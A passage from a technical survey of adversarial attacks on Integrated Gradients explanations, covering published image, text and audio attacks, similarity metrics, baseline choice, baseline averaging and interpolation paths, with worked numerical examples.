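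For example, suppose the line crosses a kink halfway, where the partial derivative with respect to some feature jumps by 9, and that feature differs from its baseline value by 1. If $w\cdot(x-x') = 1$, a perturbation with $w\cdot\delta = 0.01$ moves the crossing from 50% to 49.5% of the line and changes the feature's attribution by about 0.045. If $w\cdot(x-x') = 0.02$, the same perturbation moves the crossing to 33% and changes the attribution by 1.5. A deep network has many kinks, and an attacker can look for a perturbation that moves many crossings at once while their effects on the score cancel. Standard software cannot guide this search directly, because the second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero everywhere except at the kinks. Both Ghorbani and Dombrowski therefore searched with a softplus version of the network and then tested the resulting images on the original.

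## What experiments on trained networks have shown

A two-feature model with a kink shows that a tiny perturbation can reverse an IG explanation, but people can understand a model that small without IG. Several groups have therefore attacked the explanations of networks trained on photographs and text. Attacks tested on IG change its explanations substantially without changing the predicted label. Researchers disagree about how much of this change would matter to someone reading the explanation, and some of the recent attacks were not tested on IG.

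### The first attacks on image classifiers

Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly. They computed IG with 100 steps from a baseline filled with ImageNet's average colour. Their attack altered each photograph in 300 small steps, changing each pixel value by at most 8 of its 256 levels, about 3% of the range. From the altered versions that SqueezeNet still gave the original label, it kept the one whose explanation had changed most. The confidence of the prediction did not change significantly.

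For comparison, the experiments also included noise that randomly moved every pixel value up or down by the full 8 levels. For IG, the plain gradient and DeepLIFT, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000 afterwards. The deliberate attacks reduced the overlap much further. IG was the hardest of the three methods to attack, though the paper shows this only in plots.

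Explanations were also more robust on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues take this as support for their argument that fragility grows with the number of features. But they used a different network for CIFAR-10 and counted the top 100 pixels instead of the top 1,000, so the results are not directly comparable. Two unrelated rankings would share about 10% of their top 100 pixels by chance in a CIFAR-10 image, but only about 2% of their top 1,000 in a 224 by 224 image.

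The same paper includes attacks that move importance to a chosen region. In a photograph of a trailer truck, a perturbation of at most 8 levels moved the focus of all three explanations to a cloud above the truck, and the network still classified the image as a trailer truck. The paper reports no averages for this kind of attack because someone has to choose a region for each image.

Dombrowski and colleagues attempted the harder task of matching a whole heatmap. They drew random pairs of ImageNet photographs and altered one photograph in each pair until its explanation resembled the other's. The network was VGG-16, a larger convolutional classifier. They computed IG with 30 steps from a baseline of zero and checked that the attributions added up approximately to the score. The network's output hardly changed, as with the other explanation methods.

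This attack set no limit on the size of the perturbation, and its objective did not penalise large ones, so Dombrowski and colleagues compared the photographs before and after to check that they still looked alike. They found that the photographs closely resembled each other and that the explanations closely resembled their targets. They present the IG scores as box plots, not in a table. They also repeated the attack on three other networks and on CIFAR-10, but the detailed results there are for the plain gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation, so the evidence for IG comes from VGG-16 on ImageNet.

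### What the similarity scores reward

The result for random noise is hard to interpret. If an explanation really loses 70% of its content when the image becomes slightly grainy, it was of little use even without an attack. But the loss may partly reflect how the experimenters measured it.

Top-$k$ overlap compares only the most important features, while rank correlation compares the order of all features. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of feature pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it, so it is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) defines it as just the share of pairs that keep their order, which would be about ½ for unrelated rankings, so values from different papers are not always comparable. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two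 attribution vectors, also depends on the relative sizes of the attributions.

These measures can disagree badly. Suppose a model has five features with attributions $(6, 4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$, and an attack changes the attributions but keeps their sum at 10.6. The table ranks features by absolute value, as Ghorbani and colleagues do, but computes the cosine from signed attributions.

| New attributions | What changed | Top-2 overlap | Kendall | Cosine |
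|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3) | The three negligible features changed order | 100% | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| (6, 0.3, 4, 0.2, 0.1) | The second and third features swapped attributions | 50% | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| (14, −4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | The second feature now lowers the score | 100% | 1 | 0.65 |

Kendall's correlation is lowest for the unimportant change. Many pixels in a photograph can have tiny attributions, so rank correlation may mostly describe the order of pixels that hardly matter. Neither ranking measure detects the reversed sign in the last row.

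Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, raise another objection to top-$k$ overlap, which counts an important pixel as lost even if a neighbouring pixel replaces it. They repeated Ghorbani's attacks on IG and counted an original top pixel as kept if some new top pixel was at most one position away, including diagonally. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, small greyscale images of digits and clothes, this raised the share of top pixels counted as kept from about 40% to more than 90%. The attack budgets were large, at 0.3 and 0.1 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

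They also found that random noise can look as damaging as a deliberate attack under the usual measures. This probably depends on the data and the network, since Ghorbani and colleagues had found their attacks far more effective than noise on ImageNet. But both groups' results suggest that noise mostly causes local shifts. In Ghorbani's experiments, noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the heatmaps. The distance that the heatmap's centre of mass moved was the measure that agreed best with what people noticed in those experiments, and IG was the most robust method by that measure too.

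The 90% figure makes IG look more robust than it is, however. An MNIST image has only 784 pixels, so a tolerance of one pixel in every direction lets much of the image count as a match. If the new top 100 pixels were chosen at random, the ordinary overlap would be about 13%, but the overlap with this tolerance would be about 70%. Much of the improvement therefore comes from using a measure on which even an unrelated explanation scores well.

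The tolerance helps less in one of Kamath and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a flower, where the ordinary overlap of the top 1,000 pixels was 14%. With a tolerance of one pixel, 37% of the original top pixels had a new top pixel nearby, and with two pixels, 62% did. Kamath and colleagues point out that the important pixels in their examples stay within the flower, as a person looking at the heatmap would see.

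Whether this defence works depends on what the explanation is for. The retinal screening tool circles clusters of highlighted pixels, so a shift of one pixel would leave the circles almost where they were. The defence doesn't cover a shift from a truck to a cloud, because that shift is not local. It has no meaning for a loan application, since income and postcode may be adjacent columns in a table without being alike.

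Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that the usual tests treat two inputs as similar because they look similar to people, and largely ignore how much the output changed. Researchers using such tests can mistake a weakness of the network for a weakness of the explanation method. In one of the paper's examples, uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel changed the predicted label about half the time, and noise of up to 0.06 did so 85% of the time. The objection has some merit for IG, because a drop in the score must change the total of the attributions.

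To remedy this, Kiourti and colleagues compare explanations only between inputs that are close together and whose logits for the predicted class differ by at most $\delta$. They train a generative network for each image to produce such inputs, and average the distance between the explanations. The idea is sound, but the training objective printed in the paper does not enforce the limit on the logit difference. Its logit term is zero once the logit has fallen by $\delta$ or more, and positive otherwise, so it rewards moving the output away from the original. They also deliberately choose a large $\delta$ and rely on the unchanged label to limit the drop, which in practice is close to the label-only condition they set out to improve on.

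### Attacks without access to the network

The early attacks on images used the network's gradients, which outsiders can rarely access. In *EXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) describe an attack that needs only predictions and explanations, and they tested it on integrated gradients.

1. They find the class that the network considers second most likely for the photograph, and pick another image that the network assigns to that class with high confidence.
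2. They compute that image's explanation and select its most important positive features.
3. They blend those features faintly into the original photograph. A weight $\alpha$ of 0.06, for instance, means that each affected value is 6% from the second image and 94% from the original.

The attack takes a single step, with no search. With $\alpha = 0.06$, no pixel value can change by more than 6% of its range, or about 15 levels, which is nearly twice Ghorbani's limit. Pesce and colleagues ran it on ImageNet photographs from 500 classes, using a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, ViT-B16. To measure how much an explanation changed, they added up the absolute changes in all the attributions and divided by the total absolute attribution before the attack. A score of 0% means no change, and 200% is the maximum when both explanations have the same total absolute attribution. They compared each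 setting with Gaussian noise.

| Network | Weight $\alpha$ | Share of positive features used | Change in IG: attack | Change in IG: noise | Change in confidence: attack | Change in confidence: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.03 | 1% | 14.0% | 17.5% | 0.36% | 0.14% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.06 | 10% | 57.5% | 54.2% | 2.34% | 0.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.15 | 20% | 100.1% | 90.3% | 9.07% | 3.83% |
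| ViT-B16 | 0.03 | 1% | 12.3% | 4.2% | 0.32% | 0.06% |
| ViT-B16 | 0.06 | 10% | 62.4% | 25.1% | 2.64% | 0.46% |
| ViT-B16 | 0.15 | 20% | 115.7% | 65.3% | 9.03% | 1.72% |

Pesce and colleagues write that their method significantly outperforms the noise. That is clearly right for IG on ViT-B16, but not on ResNet-18. There, when the attack used 1% of the positive features, noise changed the explanation more at all five values of $\alpha$, and at 5% the two were nearly equal. Noise also disturbed the confidence less and left the photograph more similar to the original. The attack therefore has little advantage over noise for someone who wants to disrupt a ResNet-18 explanation and doesn't care what replaces it.

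Under noise, IG is much steadier on the vision transformer than on the ResNet, but this is not true under the attack. Part of the reason may be that vision transformers normally use GELU, a smooth activation function, while ResNet uses ReLU, which has a kink. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the activation function from the effects of the many other differences between the two networks.

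These results also don't fully support Ghorbani's finding that IG is the hardest method to attack. On ResNet-18 with $\alpha = 0.06$ and 10% of the features, the attack changed plain gradient heatmaps by 61.3%, IG by 57.5% and DeepLIFT SHAP, a variant of DeepLIFT that averages over several baselines, by 52.8%. At the strongest setting ($\alpha = 0.15$ and 80% of the features), IG changed most, by 120.9%, compared with 89.6% for the gradient heatmaps. Part of that gap arises because the gradient heatmaps contain only absolute values, so a gradient that only reverses its sign counts as no change, while an IG attribution that does so counts as a change of twice its magnitude.

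Other attacks of this kind provide less evidence about IG. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* reports attempts to match explanations taken from other photographs, with 100 random pairs for each combination of network and explanation method and up to 50,000 queries per image. It tests five methods, including gradient times input, which is closely related to IG, but not IG itself. *An Evolutionary Algorithm for Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Explainable Methods* uses semi-transparent coloured circles instead of changing individual pixels, so the search has fewer numbers to adjust. This makes the attack suitable for coarse explanations such as those of Grad-CAM and LIME. The paper's summary gives no result for IG.

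In June 2026, *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* extended such attacks to detectors of synthetic music, this time using gradients. The researchers altered 100 recordings and tested three detectors, but they attacked only Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, not integrated gradients. The study shows that an attacker can hide the changes from listeners. On a standard audio quality scale with a maximum of 4.5, the recordings altered for one detector had a median score of 4.06, compared with 2.77 for an attack that ignored human hearing.

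### Swapping words

Text has no equivalent of a 3% change to a pixel. A text classifier first converts each word, or part of a word, into a vector of several hundred numbers. IG assigns an attribution to each number, usually with a baseline of zeros, and adds these up to get one attribution per word. Replacing a word changes its vector substantially, so both the displacement from the baseline and the average gradient can change a lot.

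Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, built an attack that replaces words with synonyms. It ranks the words by how much the explanation changes when each one is blanked out. Going down the list, it tries synonyms with the same part of speech and keeps the one that changes the explanation most without changing the label. It stops when it has replaced a set share of the words. The attacker sees the model's outputs and explanations but not its gradients.

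An attack that alters the input text substantially reduced the correlation between the original and new integrated gradients attributions in all six types of network tested, including the transformers BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. This held for all five datasets of news articles and reviews. Sentences altered to change one model's explanations also changed those of other models, so an attacker may not need to query the target model.

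In one integrated gradients example, a news item about Romania's bid to host an American military base, the correlation between the word attributions before and after the attack was −0.07, while the model's confidence in the category "World" fell from 0.99 to 0.97. In another example, a film review, the correlation was 0.18.

The replacements are not always close synonyms. In the news item, "rumsfeld" became "clinton" and "location" became "places". In the review, "excitement" became "arousal" and "power" became "wattage". Ivankay and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible, but a reader would notice most of them, and replacing "rumsfeld" changes who the story is about. It is reasonable for an explanation to change when the facts in the text change. The attack picks candidate words whose vectors are close to the original word's, and the vectors for two politicians' names can evidently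 be close.

*Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (2022), which concentrated on IG, reports a similar result. Explanations changed heavily after both misspellings and synonym swaps. Misspellings are better evidence in one respect, because a person still takes the same meaning from the sentence. However, the model may split a misspelled word into quite different pieces, which changes its input far more than the reader would guess.

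### How close the results come to "arbitrary"

Of the attacks on IG, only Dombrowski's was designed to reproduce complete target explanations. In the main tests, each target was an explanation that the same method had already produced for the same network. These tests show that some images very close to a photograph of a dog have explanations like that of a cat photograph. They do not show that a nearby image can be found for an explanation that no photograph has, such as one that puts all the importance on twenty scattered pixels. A picture of a line of text was a target of this sort, but it was used in only one demonstration.

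Many different sets of attributions also produce the same heatmap. Dombrowski and colleagues discard the signs and the total, and they add up the attributions for the three colours of each pixel, which reduces 150,528 attributions to 50,176 numbers.

Without the rescaling, completeness would usually rule out an exact match. If the dog's logit is 12 above the baseline's and the cat's is 18 above, their attributions must sum to 12 and 18, so the attack can copy the pattern of the cat's explanation but not its exact values.

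Dombrowski and colleagues measure similarity in three ways, including mean squared error and correlation. Correlation is the more informative of these two, because the mean squared error is tiny for almost any pair of rescaled heatmaps, whose average value is only 0.00002. If one heatmap were spread evenly over the left half of the image and the other over the right half, their mean squared error would be only about $1.6 \times 10^{-9}$, even though their correlation would be −1.

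One could test the literal claim by drawing signed targets at random from all those whose attributions sum to the right total, then measuring how closely the attack reproduces each one. The attack probably could not reproduce some of them, such as those with large attributions for pixels that equal their baseline values. The cloud above the truck was presumably an easier target, since white pixels are far from a baseline of average colour.

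## How the choice of baseline helps or hinders an attack

IG attributes the difference between the scores at the input and the baseline to the input features. Changing the baseline can therefore change the explanation, even though the input, model and output stay the same. For $F(x) = x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, the baseline $(0,0)$ gives the attributions $(1,1)$ and the baseline $(1,-1)$ gives $(0,2)$. Both baselines have a score of 0, so both explanations add up to 2 and pass a completeness check.

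In a linear model, whoever picks the baseline can choose the attribution of every feature whose weight $w_i$ is not zero. To give feature $i$ the attribution $T_i$, they set its baseline value to $x_i - T_i/w_i$. The resulting baseline may look odd (a negative income, say), but the formula allows it. An attacker who can change only the input must use the software's baseline, and some baselines make the attack much easier than others.

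### What each baseline hides

A baseline is supposed to represent missing information, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares several ways of doing this for images. Most of them can miss important features, because a feature that equals its baseline value gets zero attribution.

| Baseline | What gets little or no attribution | What the baseline does when an attacker shifts the input |
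|---|---|---|
| One colour, such as black | Pixels of that colour | Stays where it is |
| The farthest valid image | Nothing, since every value is at least half the range away | Stays until a value crosses the middle of its range, then jumps |
| A blurred copy of the input | Pixels that resemble their neighbours | Follows the smooth part of the shift |
| Uniform random noise | Pixels that happen to match the noise | Stays, if the software reuses the same noise |
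| The input plus Gaussian noise | Pixels where the noise happens to be small | Follows the whole shift, if the software reuses the same noise |
| Many training examples, averaging the attributions | In a linear model, features near their average value | Stays where it is |

The blind spot can also be serious outside images. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a medical model that has correctly learned that low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of zero, a blood sugar of zero gets no attribution, although that level would be fatal.

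The farthest-point baseline avoids this problem but creates another, because a small change in the input can move the baseline to a distant point. For $F(x) = x_1 + x_2$ again, with both features between 0 and 1, the farthest point from the input $(0.51, 0.70)$ is $(0,0)$, and the attributions are $(0.51, 0.70)$. At $(0.49, 0.72)$ the farthest point is $(1,0)$, and the attributions are $(-0.51, 0.72)$. The output is 1.21 both times and each feature moved by only 0.02, but the first feature now appears to lower the score. With a fixed baseline, the same change would have altered each attribution by only 0.02.

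### Shifting the input or the baseline

The exact attack on the first layer adds a vector from the null space of $W$ to the input, and an equal and opposite move of the baseline does the same thing. Simpson and colleagues derive this from a more general fact. Take any shift $u$, and let $F_u(z) = F(z - u)$ be the model with its whole landscape moved by $u$. If the input and the baseline move by $u$ as well, then every gradient on the line and every displacement is the same as before, so

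$$\mathrm{IG}(x+u;\, x'+u;\, F_u) = \mathrm{IG}(x;\, x';\, F),$$

where the entries in brackets are the input, the baseline and the model. If $u$ is in the null space, $F_u$ and $F$ are the same function. Starting from the input $x - u$ instead of $x$ then gives

$$\mathrm{IG}(x-u;\, x';\, F) = \mathrm{IG}(x;\, x'+u;\, F).$$

For example, take $F(x) = (x_1+x_2)^2$ and $u = (1,-1)$. Moving the input from $(1,1)$ to $(0,2)$ with a zero baseline gives the attributions $(0,4)$. Leaving the input at $(1,1)$ and moving the baseline to $(1,-1)$ also gives $(0,4)$.

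The same identity suggests a defence. If the baseline moves by $-u$ whenever the input does, the two effects cancel and the explanation doesn't change. The Gaussian baseline moves with the input because the software computes it by adding noise to the input. Simpson and colleagues list it among four baselines they consider open to the null-space attack, but their argument is for a baseline that stays fixed while the input moves. If the software reuses the same noise and doesn't have to clip any values, the attack has no effect. If it draws new noise, the explanation changes, but no more than it would without an attack.

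A blurred baseline protects only against shifts that vary slowly across the image, because blurring preserves them and the baseline moves with the input. Blurring removes fine-grained shifts from the baseline, so an attacker would choose a fine-grained shift, which is also harder for people to see.

The Gaussian baseline also has a drawback. If the noise is weak, the baseline looks almost the same as the input and has nearly the same score. The attributions then add up to almost zero, and they no longer explain how the network got from a blank image to its prediction.

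### The input-shift test

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested what happens when someone shifts all the data and adjusts the model to match. They added a constant vector $m$ to every input and subtracted $w\cdot m$ from the constant $b$ of each first-layer neuron, where $w$ is the neuron's weights. The neuron then computes

$$w\cdot(x+m) + (b - w\cdot m) = w\cdot x + b ,$$

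so the outputs are exactly the same for every example. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable explanation should be the same too.

The network classified MNIST digits with 98.3% accuracy. In the first test, $m$ was $-1$ for every pixel, so values that had run from 0 to 1 now ran from $-1$ to 0. IG with a baseline of zero gave different heatmaps for the two versions. IG with a black baseline gave identical heatmaps, because the software used the darkest value in the data as black, and that value had also moved from 0 to $-1$.

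The black baseline failed when $m$ was a checkerboard pattern. The software still filled the baseline with a single value, which could not match a shift that varied from pixel to pixel, so the checkerboard appeared in the heatmap. In the last test, Kindermans and colleagues drew a cat and calculated the shift that, for one chosen digit, would make the product of gradient and input look like the drawing. They limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel to keep the digit visible. The cat appeared in the IG heatmaps with either baseline.

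The same trick could work on a loan application. Suppose a lender computes the score $x_1 + x_2$ and an applicant has the values $(0.9, 0.4)$. If the lender records the first feature as its difference from 0.9 and adds 0.9 to the score, the applicant's values become $(0, 0.4)$ and the score is still 1.3. With a zero baseline, the first feature's attribution falls from 0.9 to 0.

The attributions change in these tests because zero refers to a different input after the shift, not because IG misdescribes the second model. Zero degrees Celsius and zero kelvin are different temperatures in the same way. By the identity above, moving the baseline by $m$ as well would have restored the original attributions in every test. "A zero baseline" is therefore ambiguous. Many image pipelines subtract the average colour before passing the image to the network, so zero stands for that average colour rather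 than black.

This attack also requires control over both the data processing and the model, so an outsider cannot carry it out by submitting an image. Kindermans and colleagues point out that a person would notice the cat in an image but might miss a similar manipulation of audio or text.

### A baseline on a kink

The zero baseline also caused the jump in attributions for the function $9\max(x_1,x_2) - 4(x_1+x_2)$, where moving the input from $(1.01, 1)$ to $(1, 1.01)$ swapped the two features' attributions. The function has a kink along the line $x_1 = x_2$, which passes through zero. The straight path from zero to an input near the kink therefore stays close to the kink throughout, and a tiny move of the input can put the whole path on the other side.

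With the baseline $(0.5, 0)$ the result is very different.

1. On the line to $(1.01, 1)$, the first feature is always the larger one, so the gradient is $(5,-4)$ throughout. The displacement is $(0.51, 1)$ and the attributions are $(2.55, -4.00)$.
2. The line to $(1, 1.01)$ crosses the kink only after 98% of its length. The average gradient is about $(4.82, -3.82)$, the displacement is $(0.5, 1.01)$, and the attributions are $(2.41, -3.86)$.

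Each attribution now changes by 0.14 instead of 9.05, and neither changes sign. But the new baseline also changes what the attributions explain. Its score is 2.5, so the attributions add up to $-1.45$ and explain why the input scores lower than the baseline.

Roughly speaking, to prevent the attack, the baseline has to be much farther from the kink than the attacker can move the input. With the baseline $(0.01, 0)$, which is only slightly off the kink, the attributions are $(5, -4)$ at the first input and about $(0.50, 0.51)$ at the second, because the line from the baseline to the second input crosses the kink halfway.

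Moving the baseline also doesn't protect against the person who chooses it. The baseline $(0, 0.5)$ has the same score as $(0.5, 0)$ but lies on the other side of the kink. For the input $(1.01, 1)$, it gives the attributions $(-3.86, 2.41)$, so the two features swap roles although the input hasn't changed.

### Networks without constants

In some networks, a zero baseline puts every line at risk in this way. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) proves that in ReLU networks without biases (constants added by the layers), IG from a zero baseline is the product of input and gradient. The proof uses the fact that multiplying the input to such a network by a positive number $\alpha$ also multiplies the logit by $\alpha$.

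Hesse and colleagues present this as an advantage, since one gradient evaluation replaces the roughly 128 that IG needed in their experiments. But it makes IG less robust, because every kink in such a network extends in a straight line towards zero, and a single kink near the input is enough to make IG jump.

They also prove a version for functions where multiplying the input by $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha^k$. For these functions, IG is the product of input and gradient divided by $k$. The function $(x_1+x_2)^2$ has $k = 2$, which is why its attributions at $(1,1)$ were $(2,2)$ and not $(4,4)$.

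Removing the constants lowers accuracy only slightly. On ImageNet, the share of images whose correct label was among the network's top five fell by 0.2 percentage points for VGG16, 0.7 for AlexNet and 1.4 for a ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues also found that the average relative difference between IG and the product of input and gradient was between 79% and 98% in the ordinary networks and at most 1.2% in those without constants.

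*Feature Attribution from First Principles* cites evidence that the two methods nearly agree in deep ReLU networks, which is hard to reconcile with the large gap in ordinary networks. Part of the gap may come from pixels with tiny attributions, where even a negligible difference is large in relative terms. But the gap suggests that averaging the gradients noticeably changes the attributions in ordinary networks, so a jump in the gradient at the input may not carry over fully to IG.

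### How much the baseline matters in practice

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-18. The paper introduces Spectral IG, which replaces the straight-line path of integrated gradients with one that adds the broad structure of the image first and the fine detail later. It also tests Guided IG, whose path avoids steep gradients.

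They scored the explanations with DiffID, which combines two tests. The insertion test adds pixels to an image in order of importance and measures how quickly the network's confidence rises. The deletion test removes pixels in the same order and measures how quickly it falls. A good explanation has a high insertion score and a low deletion score, so DiffID subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score. In the paper's main ImageNet experiment, IG on the same network scored 0.256 for insertion and 0.097 for deletion, giving a DiffID of 0.159.

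| Method | Black baseline | Average-colour baseline | Blurred baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Replacing the black baseline with a blurred one nearly doubled IG's score and cut Spectral IG's advantage from 0.189 to 0.010. Kim and colleagues conclude that IG is highly sensitive to the baseline and that their method is not.

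Myana and colleagues found less of a pattern when they compared twelve baselines for a paper on another variant of IG. No baseline was consistently better than the others across networks. On EVA-02, a vision transformer, all five constant-colour baselines had deletion scores between 0.537 and 0.538, while a baseline made by shuffling sections of the image had a score of 0.659.

Scores like these also depend on how the test removes pixels. Sturmfels and colleagues ran deletion tests on 1,000 images and found that the blurred baseline did especially well when the test deleted pixels by blurring them. They did not name a best baseline. DiffID measures only whether the pixel ranking matches the network's behaviour on unaltered photographs, so an explanation could score well and still be easy to manipulate.

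### Averaging over baselines

One way to avoid relying on a single bad baseline is to use many. Expected gradients, which Sturmfels and colleagues discuss, computes IG from many baselines, usually training examples, and averages the results. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes another variant of IG, cites a particle physics study in which averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than a zero baseline.

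Averaging works well in the kink example. With the two baselines $(0.5, 0)$ and $(0, 0.5)$, the averaged attributions are $(-0.66, -0.79)$ at $(1.01, 1)$ and $(-0.79, -0.66)$ at $(1, 1.01)$. The change is still only 0.14, and the explanation no longer depends on which side of the kink a single baseline is on.

Sarpong and Commey write that expected gradients enforce Lipschitz stability "in expectation", meaning a limit on how fast the explanation can change relative to the input. This claim is slightly too strong for ReLU networks. Suppose the baselines in the kink example are spread evenly over the square where both features lie between 0 and 1. Moving from $(1.01, 1)$ to $(1, 1.01)$ then changes each entry of the average gradient by about 0.66, compared with 9 for the zero baseline. Making the perturbation ten times smaller reduces the change by a factor of only about six, to 0.11. The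 ratio of the change to the perturbation keeps growing as the perturbation shrinks, because some baselines are always very close to the kink, but it grows so slowly that averaging is still a large improvement.

Averaging over baselines is much less effective against the null-space attack. For each baseline, a shift $u$ adds $u_i$ times the average gradient to the attribution of feature $i$, so it changes the averaged attribution by $u_i$ times the mean of those average gradients. The attack fails only where the gradients from different baselines cancel.

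Random baselines can also make explanations unstable without an attack. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested Gradient SHAP, which uses random baselines, on networks whose output does not change when the image shifts sideways or up and down. For one picture of a T-shirt, the network gave the same probability before and after the shift, but the heatmap changed in ways the shift did not explain. They recommend baselines that the shift leaves unchanged, such as a single-colour image. An organisation that draws baselines at random could also keep drawing until it gets an explanation it likes, unless it must commit to a draw in advance.

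Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, propose a cheaper kind of averaging. They take their baselines from the line between the original baseline and the input. A gradient at the fraction $\alpha$ of the line counts only for baselines that come before it, and if the baselines are spread evenly, that is a fraction $\alpha$ of them. The average therefore reduces to a single weighted integral, which takes no longer to compute than ordinary IG:

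$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \alpha\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

The attributions now add up to the input's score minus the average score along the line, instead of $F(x) - F(x')$. In the saturated example $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, with baseline 0 and input 2, the attribution falls from 1 to 0.25 because most of the weight is on the part of the line where the score is flat.

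Kamalov and colleagues prove that if the gradients contain independent random noise, the weighting cuts the variance of the attributions to a third. They confirmed this on three functions of three variables by adding noise to the gradients in 1,000 trials. But the weighting also shrinks the attributions. For their linear function, the typical size of the noise falls by 42% and the attributions fall by 50%, so the noise grows relative to the attributions. For their quadratic function with a zero baseline, the attributions fall by only a third, so the noise shrinks relative to them.

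Unlike independent noise, an attacker's perturbation can push the gradients along the line in the same direction. It also moves the line most near the input, where this method puts the most weight. In the kink example with a zero baseline, the attack changes the attributions from $(2.53, -2)$ to $(-2, 2.53)$. These are half as large as for ordinary IG, but the two features still swap attributions.

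Neither Kamalov and colleagues nor Sturmfels and colleagues tested averaging over baselines against deliberate changes to the input. The nearest evidence comes from a black-box attack by Pesce and colleagues on a ResNet-18. The attack changed explanations from DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages over several baselines, only slightly less than those from IG. However, the two methods differ in other ways, and the attack did not take the averaging into account. An attacker with access to the network could optimise the input directly against the averaged explanation, though the computation required would grow with the number of baselines.

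## The interpolation path and the model's behaviour away from the data

Even with a fixed baseline, there are many routes from the baseline to the input. IG takes the straight line, but any smooth curve $\gamma(t)$ that runs from the baseline at $t = 0$ to the input at $t = 1$ gives attributions with the right total:

$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt .$$

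Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, use such paths to divide responsibility for a change. In their example, a firm buys goods abroad, and its spending is the quantity times the foreign price times the exchange rate. The quantity rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, which raises spending from 4 to 90. The quantity accounts for 1 of the increase of 86 if it changes first, 18 if it changes last, and about 8.6 if all three change together along a straight line. Sun and Sundararajan suggest that such figures could determine bonuses, so the choice of path could affect the bonus of the department that orders the goods.

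The simplest case is $F(x) = x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$.

1. On the straight line, both partial derivatives average ½, so the attributions are $(½, ½)$.
2. If $x_1$ rises first, its partial derivative, which equals $x_2$, is zero all the way. Then $x_2$ rises with a partial derivative of 1. The attributions are $(0,1)$.
3. If $x_2$ rises first, the attributions are $(1,0)$.

### The area between two paths

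Take two paths with the same endpoints on which $x_1$ only increases, one of them above the other in the plane. At each value of $x_1$, the partial derivatives $\partial F/\partial x_1$ on the two paths differ by the integral of the mixed second derivative over the vertical gap between them. Adding up these differences gives

$$A_1(\text{upper}) - A_1(\text{lower}) = \iint_R \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}\,dx_1\,dx_2 ,$$

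where $R$ is the region between the paths. By completeness, the second attribution differs by the same amount with the opposite sign. For $x_1x_2$ the mixed derivative is 1, so the gap is simply the area. The triangle between the straight line and the upper edges of the square has area ½, which is the difference between $(½,½)$ and $(1,0)$.

The attributions are the same on every path only if the mixed derivative is zero everywhere. This follows from a standard criterion in *Aspects of Integrability of Differential Systems and Fields* (2015): in a region without holes, the integral of $P\,dx + Q\,dy$ is independent of the path when $\partial P/\partial y = \partial Q/\partial x$. Here $P$ is $\partial F/\partial x_1$ and $Q$ is zero. The model must then be a sum of one-feature functions, $g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2)$. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) points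 out that each feature of such a model gets $g_i(x_i) - g_i(x'_i)$ whatever the path, so a lender using one could not hide anything by choosing a different path.

With other models, a path that loops can produce any split. Suppose the path for $x_1x_2$ goes clockwise round the unit square four times before taking the upper edges to $(1,1)$. By Green's theorem, which extends the area formula to closed loops, each lap adds 1 to the first attribution and subtracts 1 from the second, so the final attributions are $(5,-4)$. Varying the size, number and direction of the loops can give every pair that adds up to 1. The same method works for any smooth function of two features whose mixed derivative is nonzero somewhere.

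Sun and Sundararajan exclude loops by requiring each feature to move in only one direction. Both attributions for $x_1x_2$ then stay between 0 and 1. The rule also keeps the attribution at zero for any feature that equals its baseline value. Kavak and Wachinger note that a freely curving path can change this attribution. For example, with the input $(1,0)$ to $x_1x_2$, a path through $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ gives the attributions $(1,-1)$, although $x_2$ starts and ends at zero.

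### Blends unlike any real data

A weakness of the straight line is that it can pass through inputs unlike any in the data. Suppose a loan applicant is 40 years old, has worked for 16 years and earns 60,000 dollars, and the baseline is all zeros. The point a quarter of the way along the line is then a ten-year-old who has worked for four years and earns 15,000 dollars. No lender has data on such applicants, so neither training nor testing determines how the model scores them. But IG gives the gradient at this point the same weight as the gradient at the real application.

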